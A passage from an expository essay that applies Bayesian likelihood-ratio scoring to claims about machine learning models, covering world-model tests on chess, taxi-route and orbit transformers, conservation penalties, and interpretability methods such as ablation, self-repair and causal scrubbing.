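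In the interleukin-2 results, a validation is about 7 times as probable for a true hypothesis as for a false one (a likelihood ratio of 0.580/0.082), which is 2.8 bits of evidence for the hypothesis. If one in ten of the hypotheses submitted is true, a validated one has a probability of only 0.44. Huang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every submitted hypothesis is false and so every validation is wrong. A failure to validate is only 1.1 bits of evidence against a hypothesis, so POPPER is a poor instrument for refuting the hypothesis itself.

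### Controlling false discoveries

Someone who tests many hypotheses may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hypotheses among those she accepts. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found rates between 0.4 and 0.95 when language models searched for patterns in other models' behavior without statistical safeguards.

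They first added eBH, a known procedure that ranks the e-values of K hypotheses and accepts the top k as discoveries, where k is the largest number for which the k-th highest e-value is at least K/(αk). With 20 hypotheses and α = 0.1, a single discovery requires an e-value of at least 200, but four discoveries require only 50 each. This lowered the false discovery rate to about the target of 0.1, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

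Part of the loss comes from having to fix K in advance. Someone who allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 20 has to meet thresholds five times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested but restricts how the search can respond to results. When choosing the next test, the search can use each e-value's rough size but not its exact value, and it must drop a hypothesis once that hypothesis has a high enough e-value or has used up its share of tests. In their comparison, DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods at the same limit.

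None of this establishes that a test bears on the hypothesis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated science, observes that software can now compute p-values routinely but cannot reliably decide whether a test is appropriate. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) likewise treats how to collect data efficiently and what the data are testing as separate questions. DISCO avoids some of the difficulty because its hypotheses concern how often a model produces a certain output, such as whether at least 40% of its pictures of cats in kitchens show orange cats. A tester can request pictures and count the orange cats, provided she has a reliable way to identify them.

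## Scoring requirements on what a model has learned

Counting can settle a claim about how often a model produces a certain output, but people also make claims about what a model has learned. Suppose a company trains a neural network to predict the next move in chess games. One engineer claims that the network makes a legal move in every position that can arise. Another claims that it has learned the rules of chess. A single illegal move refutes the first claim but only lowers the probability of the second.

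The first claim has the form "the model follows rule R on every input in this set". Testing it requires few auxiliary assumptions. The rule checker must be correct, and the tester must run the intended version of the model with the intended settings. Once she has reproduced an illegal move and checked it against the rules, almost nothing except the claim could be wrong.

"It has learned R" and "it represents R approximately" are claims about what underlies the model's outputs. To derive a prediction from either, the researcher needs a further auxiliary hypothesis about how a model that had learned R would behave in her test.

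### One illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, study the exact claim. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one available. They trained 24 chess models, using six sets of games and four training methods. The models trained on the large datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on test games. At 99.98%, a tester who tried 1,000 independent positions would have an 82% chance of seeing no illegal move.

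They therefore searched for counterexamples. Their strongest adversary plays white and always picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. Against models trained on ten million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games. A model trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 39% of games that began with openings from its training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

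The adversary's success alone is weak evidence about whether a model has learned the rules in some looser sense. An evaluator might think that a model with a good grasp of the rules would still have a 90% chance of slipping at least once in 1,000 such games, and that a model without one would be certain to slip. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, which lowers the log-odds of the claim by 0.15 bits. The full record is much stronger evidence, because the failure rate more than doubles as the openings become less familiar, as one would expect if the model relies on resemblance to games in its training data.

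A claim about representation can also hold when a claim about behavior fails. Balogh and Jelasity trained a linear probe, a simple formula that computes the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. They then attacked the network trained on human games by choosing moves that made the probe less accurate. In about 81% of the cases where this made the network produce an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the board the probe reconstructed. The network therefore often contained enough information to rule the move out, but testing whether it used that information requires intervening inside the network.

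### The street map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained on taxi directions had learned the street map of Manhattan. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

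Earlier studies had checked whether a model's next step was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that passing this test can be weak evidence of what a model has learned. In their version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until all of them are full. With columns 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random, without using the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. A program that has learned the state of the board is therefore at most about 1% more likely to make a legal move than this one, so a pass on one randomly chosen position provides about 0.014 bits of evidence.

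They imposed two stronger requirements. The first, which they call compression, is that the model should allow the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second is that if two routes lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that are legal only after the first route and reject them after the second. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model gets right. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

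| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results refute the exact claim that a model allows the same continuations after any two routes to the same state. They also refute the claim that a model's preferred turn is always legal, since no model was perfect and the figures of 1.00 are rounded. The looser claim that a model has learned the map depends on several auxiliary hypotheses.

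One choice is the probability above which a turn counts as allowed. A transformer gives some probability to every turn, so Vafa and colleagues needed a threshold, which they usually set at 0.01. They correctly report that no threshold makes any of the models coherent, but the size of the failure varies a lot. In a smaller sample, the random-walk model's compression was 0.46 at a threshold of 0.01 and 0.79 at 0.0001, where its distinction recall was still 0.97. At 0.000001, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. The model trained on shortest paths never had a recall above 0.29, so the case against it depends much less on the threshold.

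The scoring is also strict, because the test samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes and gives a score of zero if there is a single disagreement. If disagreements were independent and equally likely everywhere, a disagreement rate of only 2.3% of continuations would produce a compression score of 0.50. That would be a poor result for an exact claim but a fairly good one for an approximate claim.

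Vafa and colleagues checked whether the model might have the right map and just make occasional errors. They took correct routes, introduced random errors at the random-walk model's error rate, and reconstructed a map from the result. This map was much closer to the real one than the map reconstructed from the model's own routes, where some streets had impossible orientations. They also ran the tests on two existing models of the board game Othello. One trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, whereas one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. The first result works like a positive control because it shows that a real transformer can pass the tests.

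### Later work on the taxi test

*World Modeling in Transformers*, a reply from September 2026, challenges another auxiliary assumption, that a model that represents its current location will pass the compression test. The experiment kept the two routes fixed and moved the goal farther away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although a probe could still read the correct shared intersection after both routes in 99.8% of conditions.

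If each pair either passes or fails, about 83% of the pairs with the farthest goals failed, nearly always with the correct intersection still readable. Let F be a pair's failure and T the claim that the network encodes the intersection at the end of both routes. P(F | T) is then about 0.83, and since P(F | not-T) cannot exceed 1, the failure can count against T by at most 0.27 bits. It counts more heavily against the claim that the model can keep track of its position for the rest of the journey. *World Modeling in Transformers* attributes the low scores partly to the model losing track of its position in conditions outside its training range, so the test detects a real weakness.

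*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) addresses the same difficulty by testing only pairs that require no longer planning than the training routes did. This makes a failure better evidence of a faulty map, but a pass supports a claim about a narrower set of journeys.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), models trained to predict several turns at once also scored better on compression and detours. However, the detours occurred at only 1% of turns, and even the original shortest-path model completed 66% of its routes at that rate. The 2024 scores describe particular models and don't establish a limit on transformers.

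### Orbits without gravity

In the second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ask whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. Accurate predictions alone do not show that it has, because Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them by a force.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. To count as having learned Newtonian mechanics, the model also had to generalize according to the state that mechanics uses, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 100 small datasets for new tasks whose answers depended only on this state. The model often gave similar answers for very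 different states and different answers for similar ones.

In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search found a different formula in each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and never found Newton's.

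The fine-tuned model's predictions did not fit Newton's law, which refutes the exact claim that they follow it. Inferring that the original model had not learned the law requires assuming that fine-tuning draws on what a model has already learned, that the model had the necessary information, and that the regression would recover the law from good but imperfect predictions.

Vafa and colleagues took some care over the last two. A light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, so they gave the model the true force at two points in each test orbit, leaving only the distance to vary. They also gave the true state to a simple "oracle" that predicts from the most similar known cases. The regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, which shows that the regression can work. A more informative test would add errors as large as the transformer's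 to the true forces and check whether the regression still found the law. The oracle also received the masses and velocities directly, whereas the transformer had to infer what it could from positions. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) removes this difference by including planetary controls that share the same velocities and masses.

Their Othello results show how misleading a low score can be. They fine-tuned models on arbitrary yes-or-no labels for boards, then measured how consistently each model treated the same board and how well it separated different boards, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for separation, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when the task was to say which player had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the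 untrained one 75.4%. An evaluator who saw only the first set of scores might wrongly conclude that the games had taught the transformer nothing about the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models learn just enough about the board to work out the legal moves. Consistent with this, the trained transformer was worse at separating boards that had the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 instead of 0.63. If they are right, the failure counts much more against the claim that the model has learned the full board than against the claim that it has learned something about the board.

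They also gave three leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems and the size of the force at ten of the 450 points in each. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces. The obvious auxiliary hypothesis to blame is that a model that knows the law will recognize when it applies.

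### Whether the encoding was at fault

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the failure on orbits. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so the vectors initially held no information about which bins were close together in space. After training, a linear probe could recover positions from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate distances, it is hard for the model to calculate a force that depends on distance.

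Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs to keep small errors from accumulating. When a model was given 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it was given only two positions, probes recovered the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. They conclude that the first kind of model fits ellipses, like Kepler, while the second computes forces, like Newton.

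This does not show that the 2025 model had learned Newton's law, and Liu and colleagues agree that it had not. Their results count against the broader claim that transformers cannot learn such a law without having the physics built in. But their test was easier, because they used one central body of fixed mass, which left the model no masses to work out, and looked for the force with a probe instead of fine-tuning the model on a new task.

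Part of the probe's success may also follow from good prediction alone. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network that predicts the next position from the last two has to handle all three positions, and a linear probe can add and subtract them. The probe could therefore find the components of the force even if the network makes no other use of those components, so passing the test is weaker evidence than it looks.

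Claims about learned physics also need a stated range. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five architectures on eight kinds of physical system and 25 test conditions, and found that the models' abilities depended heavily on the conditions and the training data. A claim like "it has learned fluid dynamics" can't be scored until someone specifies which flows it covers and how large an error is acceptable.

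### A penalty is an assumption about errors

Engineers often build requirements into a model's training or evaluation. Suppose a model predicts a planet's motion, and the planet's energy should stay constant. Let r be the change in energy. A common method adds a penalty λr² to the model's loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimize. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

This penalty is equivalent to an assumption about errors. If energy is conserved and the errors in r follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability density of r is

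p(r) = exp(−r² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Taking the negative natural logarithm gives

−ln p(r) = r² / (2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π))

The second term is the same for every r as long as σ is fixed. The penalty relative to r = 0 is therefore λr², with

**λ = 1 / (2σ²)**

Natural logarithms measure the penalty in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If σ is 0.1, then λ is 50, and a violation of r = 1 costs 50 nats. As σ approaches zero, λ grows without limit, and any violation has an infinite penalty. A hard constraint is this limit, and it has the same effect as a veto. (For the equivalence to hold in training, the rest of the loss must also be a negative log-likelihood.)

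A hard constraint is risky when the data come from instruments. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that a detector's finite resolution can break a symmetry that the underlying physics obeys. A model that enforces the symmetry exactly may then be unable to represent the function the researchers want.

### Allowing for a gross error

Even with σ above zero, the Gaussian assumption makes large errors almost impossible. Suppose the tester thinks that 5% of her measurements go badly wrong, and that the errors in those cases have a standard deviation of 1. She replaces the single Gaussian with a weighted average:

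p(r) = 0.95 × N(r; 0.1) + 0.05 × N(r; 1)

Here N(r; σ) is the Gaussian density with mean zero. At r = 0 this gives 3.81. At r = 1 the first term is negligible and the second gives 0.0121. The penalty relative to r = 0 is ln(3.81 / 0.0121), or about 5.75 nats instead of 50.

| Violation r | Penalty with one Gaussian (nats) | Penalty with a 5% chance of gross error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
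| 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 450 | 9.75 |

The added term is an auxiliary hypothesis written as a likelihood. If T is the claim that energy is conserved and A is the claim that the measurement did not go badly wrong, the formula is the same average over A and not-A that the chemist used for her thermometer.

To turn the penalty into a loss for T, she also needs a rival. Suppose that under the rival, energy is not conserved and r has a standard deviation of 1. The rival's density at r = 1 is then 0.242, and the likelihood ratio is 0.0121 / 0.242, or 0.05. With the single Gaussian, the ratio would have been about 3 × 10⁻²¹, close to a refutation. With the allowance for gross errors, T loses 4.3 bits, and no single violation, however large, can make it lose more than that against this rival.

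### How people can abuse the error term

Someone who wants to protect T can choose the error term after seeing the failure. If she raises σ from 0.1 to 1, the penalty for r = 1 drops from 50 nats to 0.5. But because σ is no longer fixed, she also has to count the term ln σ, which rises by 2.3 nats for every measurement and is hidden if she reports only the squared term. If 99 of 100 measurements are off by 0.1 and one is off by 1, the larger σ makes the total about 132 nats worse.

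The 5% allowance does much better on the same data. It adds at most 0.05 nats to the loss on each ordinary measurement, or about 5 in all, and reduces the loss on the odd one by about 44. She should still estimate the 5% from measurements of known quantities and apply the same allowance to every theory that relies on the instrument. If she sets it to 50%, a violation of r = 1 only halves T's odds against the rival above, but a perfect result multiplies them by only 5.5 instead of 9.5.

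She has little reason to allow for measurement error when she calculates the energy from the model's own predictions, because no instrument is involved and she can repeat the calculation. If r is 1 every time, the model violates conservation on that input, and the exact claim is refuted. Here σ describes how closely the model is supposed to obey the law, so she has to state it as part of the claim. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) calls for standardized, automated measures of such violations, but someone has to set the tolerance σ before a measured violation can be turned into a score.

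Building the requirement into training also makes a later pass weaker evidence. If the architecture prevents the energy from changing, the model will pass regardless of what else it has learned, so the likelihood ratio is 1. With a soft penalty, the ratio may be only slightly above 1. A model can conserve energy perfectly by predicting that the planet's position and velocity never change. Training on one requirement also doesn't guarantee that a model will meet a related one. Balogh and Jelasity trained half of their chess models to report the positions of the pieces as well as to predict moves, and this had a negligible effect on how often the adversaries could force an illegal move.

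## Scoring an interpretability claim that fails its test

Researchers change a network's internal activity and see how the output responds to find out whether the network uses the information that a probe can read from it. This method is central to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal parts. A typical claim in this field is that a particular circuit (a small set of components) carries out a particular behavior.

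In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made a claim of this kind about GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, and the circuit they propose for it contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. On their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "John", and three Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

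### What a circuit claim requires

Researchers test such claims by ablation, removing a component's contribution. Later computations in the network still require a value there, so researchers substitute one. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and activation patching uses a value recorded on a different input, such as the same sentence with other names.

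They then measure how much the behavior changes. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 in the intact model, which gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

A circuit claim leads to several requirements:

- The circuit alone should reproduce the behavior when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness, and their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.
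- Removing the circuit should damage the behavior.
- The circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. To test this completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked that the two still performed alike.
- The circuit should contain nothing superfluous.

Their circuit did well on completeness when they removed heads at random or by type. But they also reported that a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the original logit difference.

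### What an ablation takes for granted

Suppose researchers ablate a circuit and the behavior hardly changes. This counts against the claim only if the replacement activations were realistic, no other component compensated for the loss, the inputs were representative, and the metric captured the behavior. Any of these auxiliary hypotheses can be false.

Replacement activations can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that setting a head to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though the head had supported that word. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, patched in activations from altered sentences and found that, on two tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the proposed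 circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros instead.

The inputs matter because a network may handle similar sentences differently. Wang and colleagues built their examples from 15 templates in which only the wrong name occurs twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. An ablation that fails on such sentences counts against a general claim about how the model identifies names, but much less against a claim restricted to the original templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the same circuit on variants with repeated names and noted that few earlier studies had tested circuits outside the format used to find them.

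The logit difference also does not detect any change that scales the probabilities of the two names it compares by the same factor, because it equals the natural logarithm of their ratio. For example, it stays the same if an ablation halves the probability of both "Mary" and "John".

### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found a case of compensation. They had good evidence that the three Name Movers copy names. These heads attended strongly to the correct name, and in a separate check each copied the name it was given more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Yet knocking out all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

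They then knocked out the Name Movers, searched again for heads that directly affect the output, and selected eight that had taken over. Four of these Backup Name Movers closely resembled the originals. The other four behaved differently before the knockout, for instance by copying both names equally.

They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, which counts against dropout as the general explanation.

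Rushing and Nanda made compensation measurable. They first calculate a head's direct effect, which is the part of the correct word's score that comes straight from the head's output. If nothing later in the network responds to an ablation, the score should change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. Any gap is self-repair:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

In their example, a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3, so the drop measured by ablation is only two fifths of the head's direct contribution.

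They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that removing a head improved the prediction. An analyst therefore can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage, such as 60%, to every ablation effect.

Self-repair does not always involve a backup component. Before a model computes its scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the combined output of all the components by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes this output smaller, so LayerNorm divides by less and magnifies whatever is left. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then

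change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step.

### Scoring one failed ablation

Suppose an analyst claims that three heads do the copying in a task like this one, and gives this claim, T, a prior of 0.6. If T is true and all the auxiliaries hold, ablating the heads must reduce the logit difference by at least half. When she ablates them, it falls by only 5%, which is the failure F. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

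Before the test, she thought that if T was true, there was a 0.3 chance that other heads would compensate. She also thought there was an independent 0.1 chance that the set-up was faulty because of the replacement activations, the inputs or the metric.

| If T is true | Probability | Probability of F in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up sound, no compensation | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Set-up sound, compensation | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.243 |
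| Set-up faulty | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

P(F | T) is therefore 0.293. If the heads do not do the copying, she expects a failure 90% of the time with a sound set-up and half the time with a faulty one, so

P(F | not-T) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

The likelihood ratio is 0.293/0.86, or 0.34, which is a score of −1.55 bits. The odds of T fall from 1.5 to 0.51, and its probability from 0.60 to 0.34.

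She now tests for compensation separately, by measuring whether the direct effects of other heads rise after the ablation. She thinks the test detects compensation 90% of the time when it has occurred and gives a false alarm 10% of the time in every other case. She assumes that if T is false, these heads did no copying, so there was nothing to compensate for.

If the test detects compensation, the two results together have these probabilities:

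P(F and detection | T) = 0.243 × 0.9 + 0.050 × 0.1 = 0.224

P(F and detection | not-T) = 0.86 × 0.1 = 0.086

The ratio is now 2.6, and the probability of T rises to 0.80. If the test finds no compensation, the ratio is 0.069/0.774, or 0.09, and the probability of T falls to 0.12.

| Evidence | Total score | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ablation | 0 | 0.60 |
| Failed ablation | −1.55 bits | 0.34 |
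| Failed ablation, compensation detected | +1.38 bits | 0.80 |
| Failed ablation, no compensation detected | −3.48 bits | 0.12 |

T can be more probable after a failed test than it was before, as with the powder that seemed to melt at 78 °C. If other heads start copying names once these three are removed, that is good evidence that the three had been copying names.

This depends on false alarms being rare. When a head that has nothing to do with copying is removed, LayerNorm can magnify the direct effects of the remaining heads, and a crude test might mistake this for compensation. If false alarms happened half the time, detecting compensation would raise the probability of T back only to 0.46. The analyst can estimate the false alarm rate by ablating heads that she knows play no part in the task, as negative controls.

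### Six circuits under formal tests

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by measures they had devised for it. Shi and colleagues turned similar requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier work. They count a circuit's edges, the connections between its components, as well as the components.

Their three strictest tests check whether a circuit is ideal. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be statistically independent of the full model's performance. In the minimality test, removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an irrelevant edge. They simulate removing an irrelevant edge by adding random paths to the circuit and deleting an edge from those paths.

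| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, two circuits | Reverse a sequence; find the proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict a variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Name the recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Give an end year later than the start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

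The two Tracr circuits are positive controls. Tracr translates a program into the weights of a transformer, so the researchers knew the right circuit in advance. Both passed, which is reassuring, but two controls are very few. Even a test that wrongly failed 77% of correct circuits would have about a 5% chance of passing both. Programs written into a network may also be much tidier than anything a network learns in training.

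Failing the equivalence test gives little information about how far a circuit is from the model, because the test records only which of the two scores higher on each example. A circuit that scored a thousandth lower every time would fail, although it would be an excellent approximation for most purposes.

Shi and colleagues therefore compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model's behavior significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. They conclude that these circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

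So how much a failed test counts against a circuit depends on what was claimed about it. Researchers could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model. This result nearly refutes the claim that every edge is needed, but it hardly lowers the probability that most of the relevant computation passes through each circuit.

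### Axioms with an error rate

A circuit claim identifies which components matter, but an interpretation may also describe what each one computes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four axioms for such interpretations. Each axiom allows an error rate ε, the share of inputs on which it may fail.

They treat an interpretation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. To compare the two, the analyst needs rules for translating activations into the program's symbols and back. Two axioms require each step of the program to produce the same symbols as the corresponding part of the network after translation, both when the step starts from the network's own previous state and when the program has run from the beginning. The other two require the output to stay the same when the analyst replaces one part of the network,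 or all parts up to some point, with the program.

Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two are wrong on the same input, the whole program is wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. They concluded that the first block of the network splits the formula into clauses and that the second tries different choices of true and false. For the first block, the symbols matched on every test formula. They still reported an ε of 0.0000374 rather than zero, because they always give the upper 95% confidence limit. The chemist needed the same caution when none of her 40 positive controls failed.

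They compared two descriptions of what neurons in the second block respond to. One used decision trees, and the other used simpler rules in which a neuron responds if any of several choices satisfies the formula.

| Failure rate, hidden layer of the second block | Decision trees | Simpler rules |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts the wrong internal state | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Output changes when the program replaces the network | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

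The simpler rules predict the neurons less accurately but reproduce the final answer slightly better. Someone who tested only the output would have preferred the simpler rules, even though they describe the inside of the network less accurately.

The rates also depend on how the analyst translates between symbols and activations. In the output test, Palumbo and colleagues gave the active neurons an artificially high activation. Without this change, the error rate with decision trees rose from about 1% to 25%. They also tested an earlier interpretation of a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock). The interpretation failed on essentially every input when they rounded one component's internal values to one decimal place, but it never failed when they counted values as equal if they had the same effect later in the network.

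An ε of 0.18 is therefore a failure rate under one translation, not an 18% probability that the interpretation is false. To score the interpretation, the analyst still has to specify how large an error her claim permits and how often a wrong interpretation would perform equally well.

### Why causal scrubbing and causal abstraction disagree

Two older methods also test claims about what components compute, and they can give opposite results for the same claim. Both use activations from other inputs.

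Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses only replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis says that a component registers only whether a number is greater than 3, the tester may replace its activation for 5 with its activation for 8, and the network's average performance should not change.

Causal abstraction treats the hypothesis as a simplified causal model of the network. In Atticus Geiger and colleagues' practical version, the tester may also replace the activation for 5 with the one for 2. She then makes the corresponding change in the hypothesis and checks whether the network and the hypothesis give the same output for each input.

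*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) traces the disagreements to such differences in design. Suppose the hypothesis is that every component matters and stores everything it receives. Causal scrubbing then permits no replacements, so the hypothesis always passes, whereas causal abstraction permits replacements that can show the hypothesis is false.

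Averaging causes another disagreement. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 et al., 2023) describes a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives a total 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, causal scrubbing allows the tester to replace it at random. The error falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis passes. Comparing the outputs one by one would have revealed the changes.

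Causal scrubbing is stricter than causal abstraction in other respects. If one component influences the output along several paths, causal scrubbing can give it a different input on each path, as though it were several components. This can create combinations that the usual form of causal abstraction never produces, and a hypothesis may fail on them.

Both methods can also penalize good approximations heavily. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, and a hypothesis that describes the same calculation with slightly less numerical precision. The hypothesis gets each step almost exactly right, but the tiny errors grow until its outputs have nothing in common with the network's. This failure is almost certain even if the hypothesis describes every step well, so it is very weak evidence against a claim about the steps.

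### Which assumptions researchers disclose

A reader can estimate P(F | T) only if she knows which assumptions the test relies on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers seldom state them. They want any paper that makes a causal claim to list its identification assumptions, the conditions under which its experiments would establish that claim. For activation patching, these include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate dormant pathways, and that the metric reflects the behavior. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

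Lin and Liu had two people assess 30 papers. Neither found a section devoted to identification assumptions in any of them. In 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how disagreements were settled, the authors used a validation measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the assessors read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text contains a dedicated section. The assessors' agreement about disclosure was also poor, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller audit of ten papers searched the main text and also found no dedicated section, though six papers partly discussed their assumptions. But that audit relied on one assessor and a hand-picked sample.

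Lin and Liu are also somewhat unfair in criticizing Wang and colleagues for never engaging with a concern about parallel pathways, because that concern appeared in a 2024 paper, after Wang and colleagues had published. Wang and colleagues had also already described the backup heads and reported that their circuit failed the hardest completeness test. Their paper would still have been easier to assess if it had listed its assumptions in one place.

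### Strict rejection or a graded score

One of the developers of causal scrubbing, commenting on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, defends the method's strictness. The hypothesis being tested predicts that none of the permitted replacements will affect the average output. The developer does not see how a hypothesis could be true if this prediction fails, and has little sympathy for complaints that the standard is too high, but is somewhat unsure how bad a middling score is.

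The argument is sound for a hypothesis that specifies exactly which components matter and which do not. Compensation by an unlisted head cannot explain away a failed test of such a hypothesis, because the hypothesis includes the claim that the head is irrelevant. In the scored example, the failed ablation and the detected compensation would together refute the claim that no other head can affect the copying, unless the detection was a false alarm. The claim that the three heads normally do the copying would still have a probability of 0.80.

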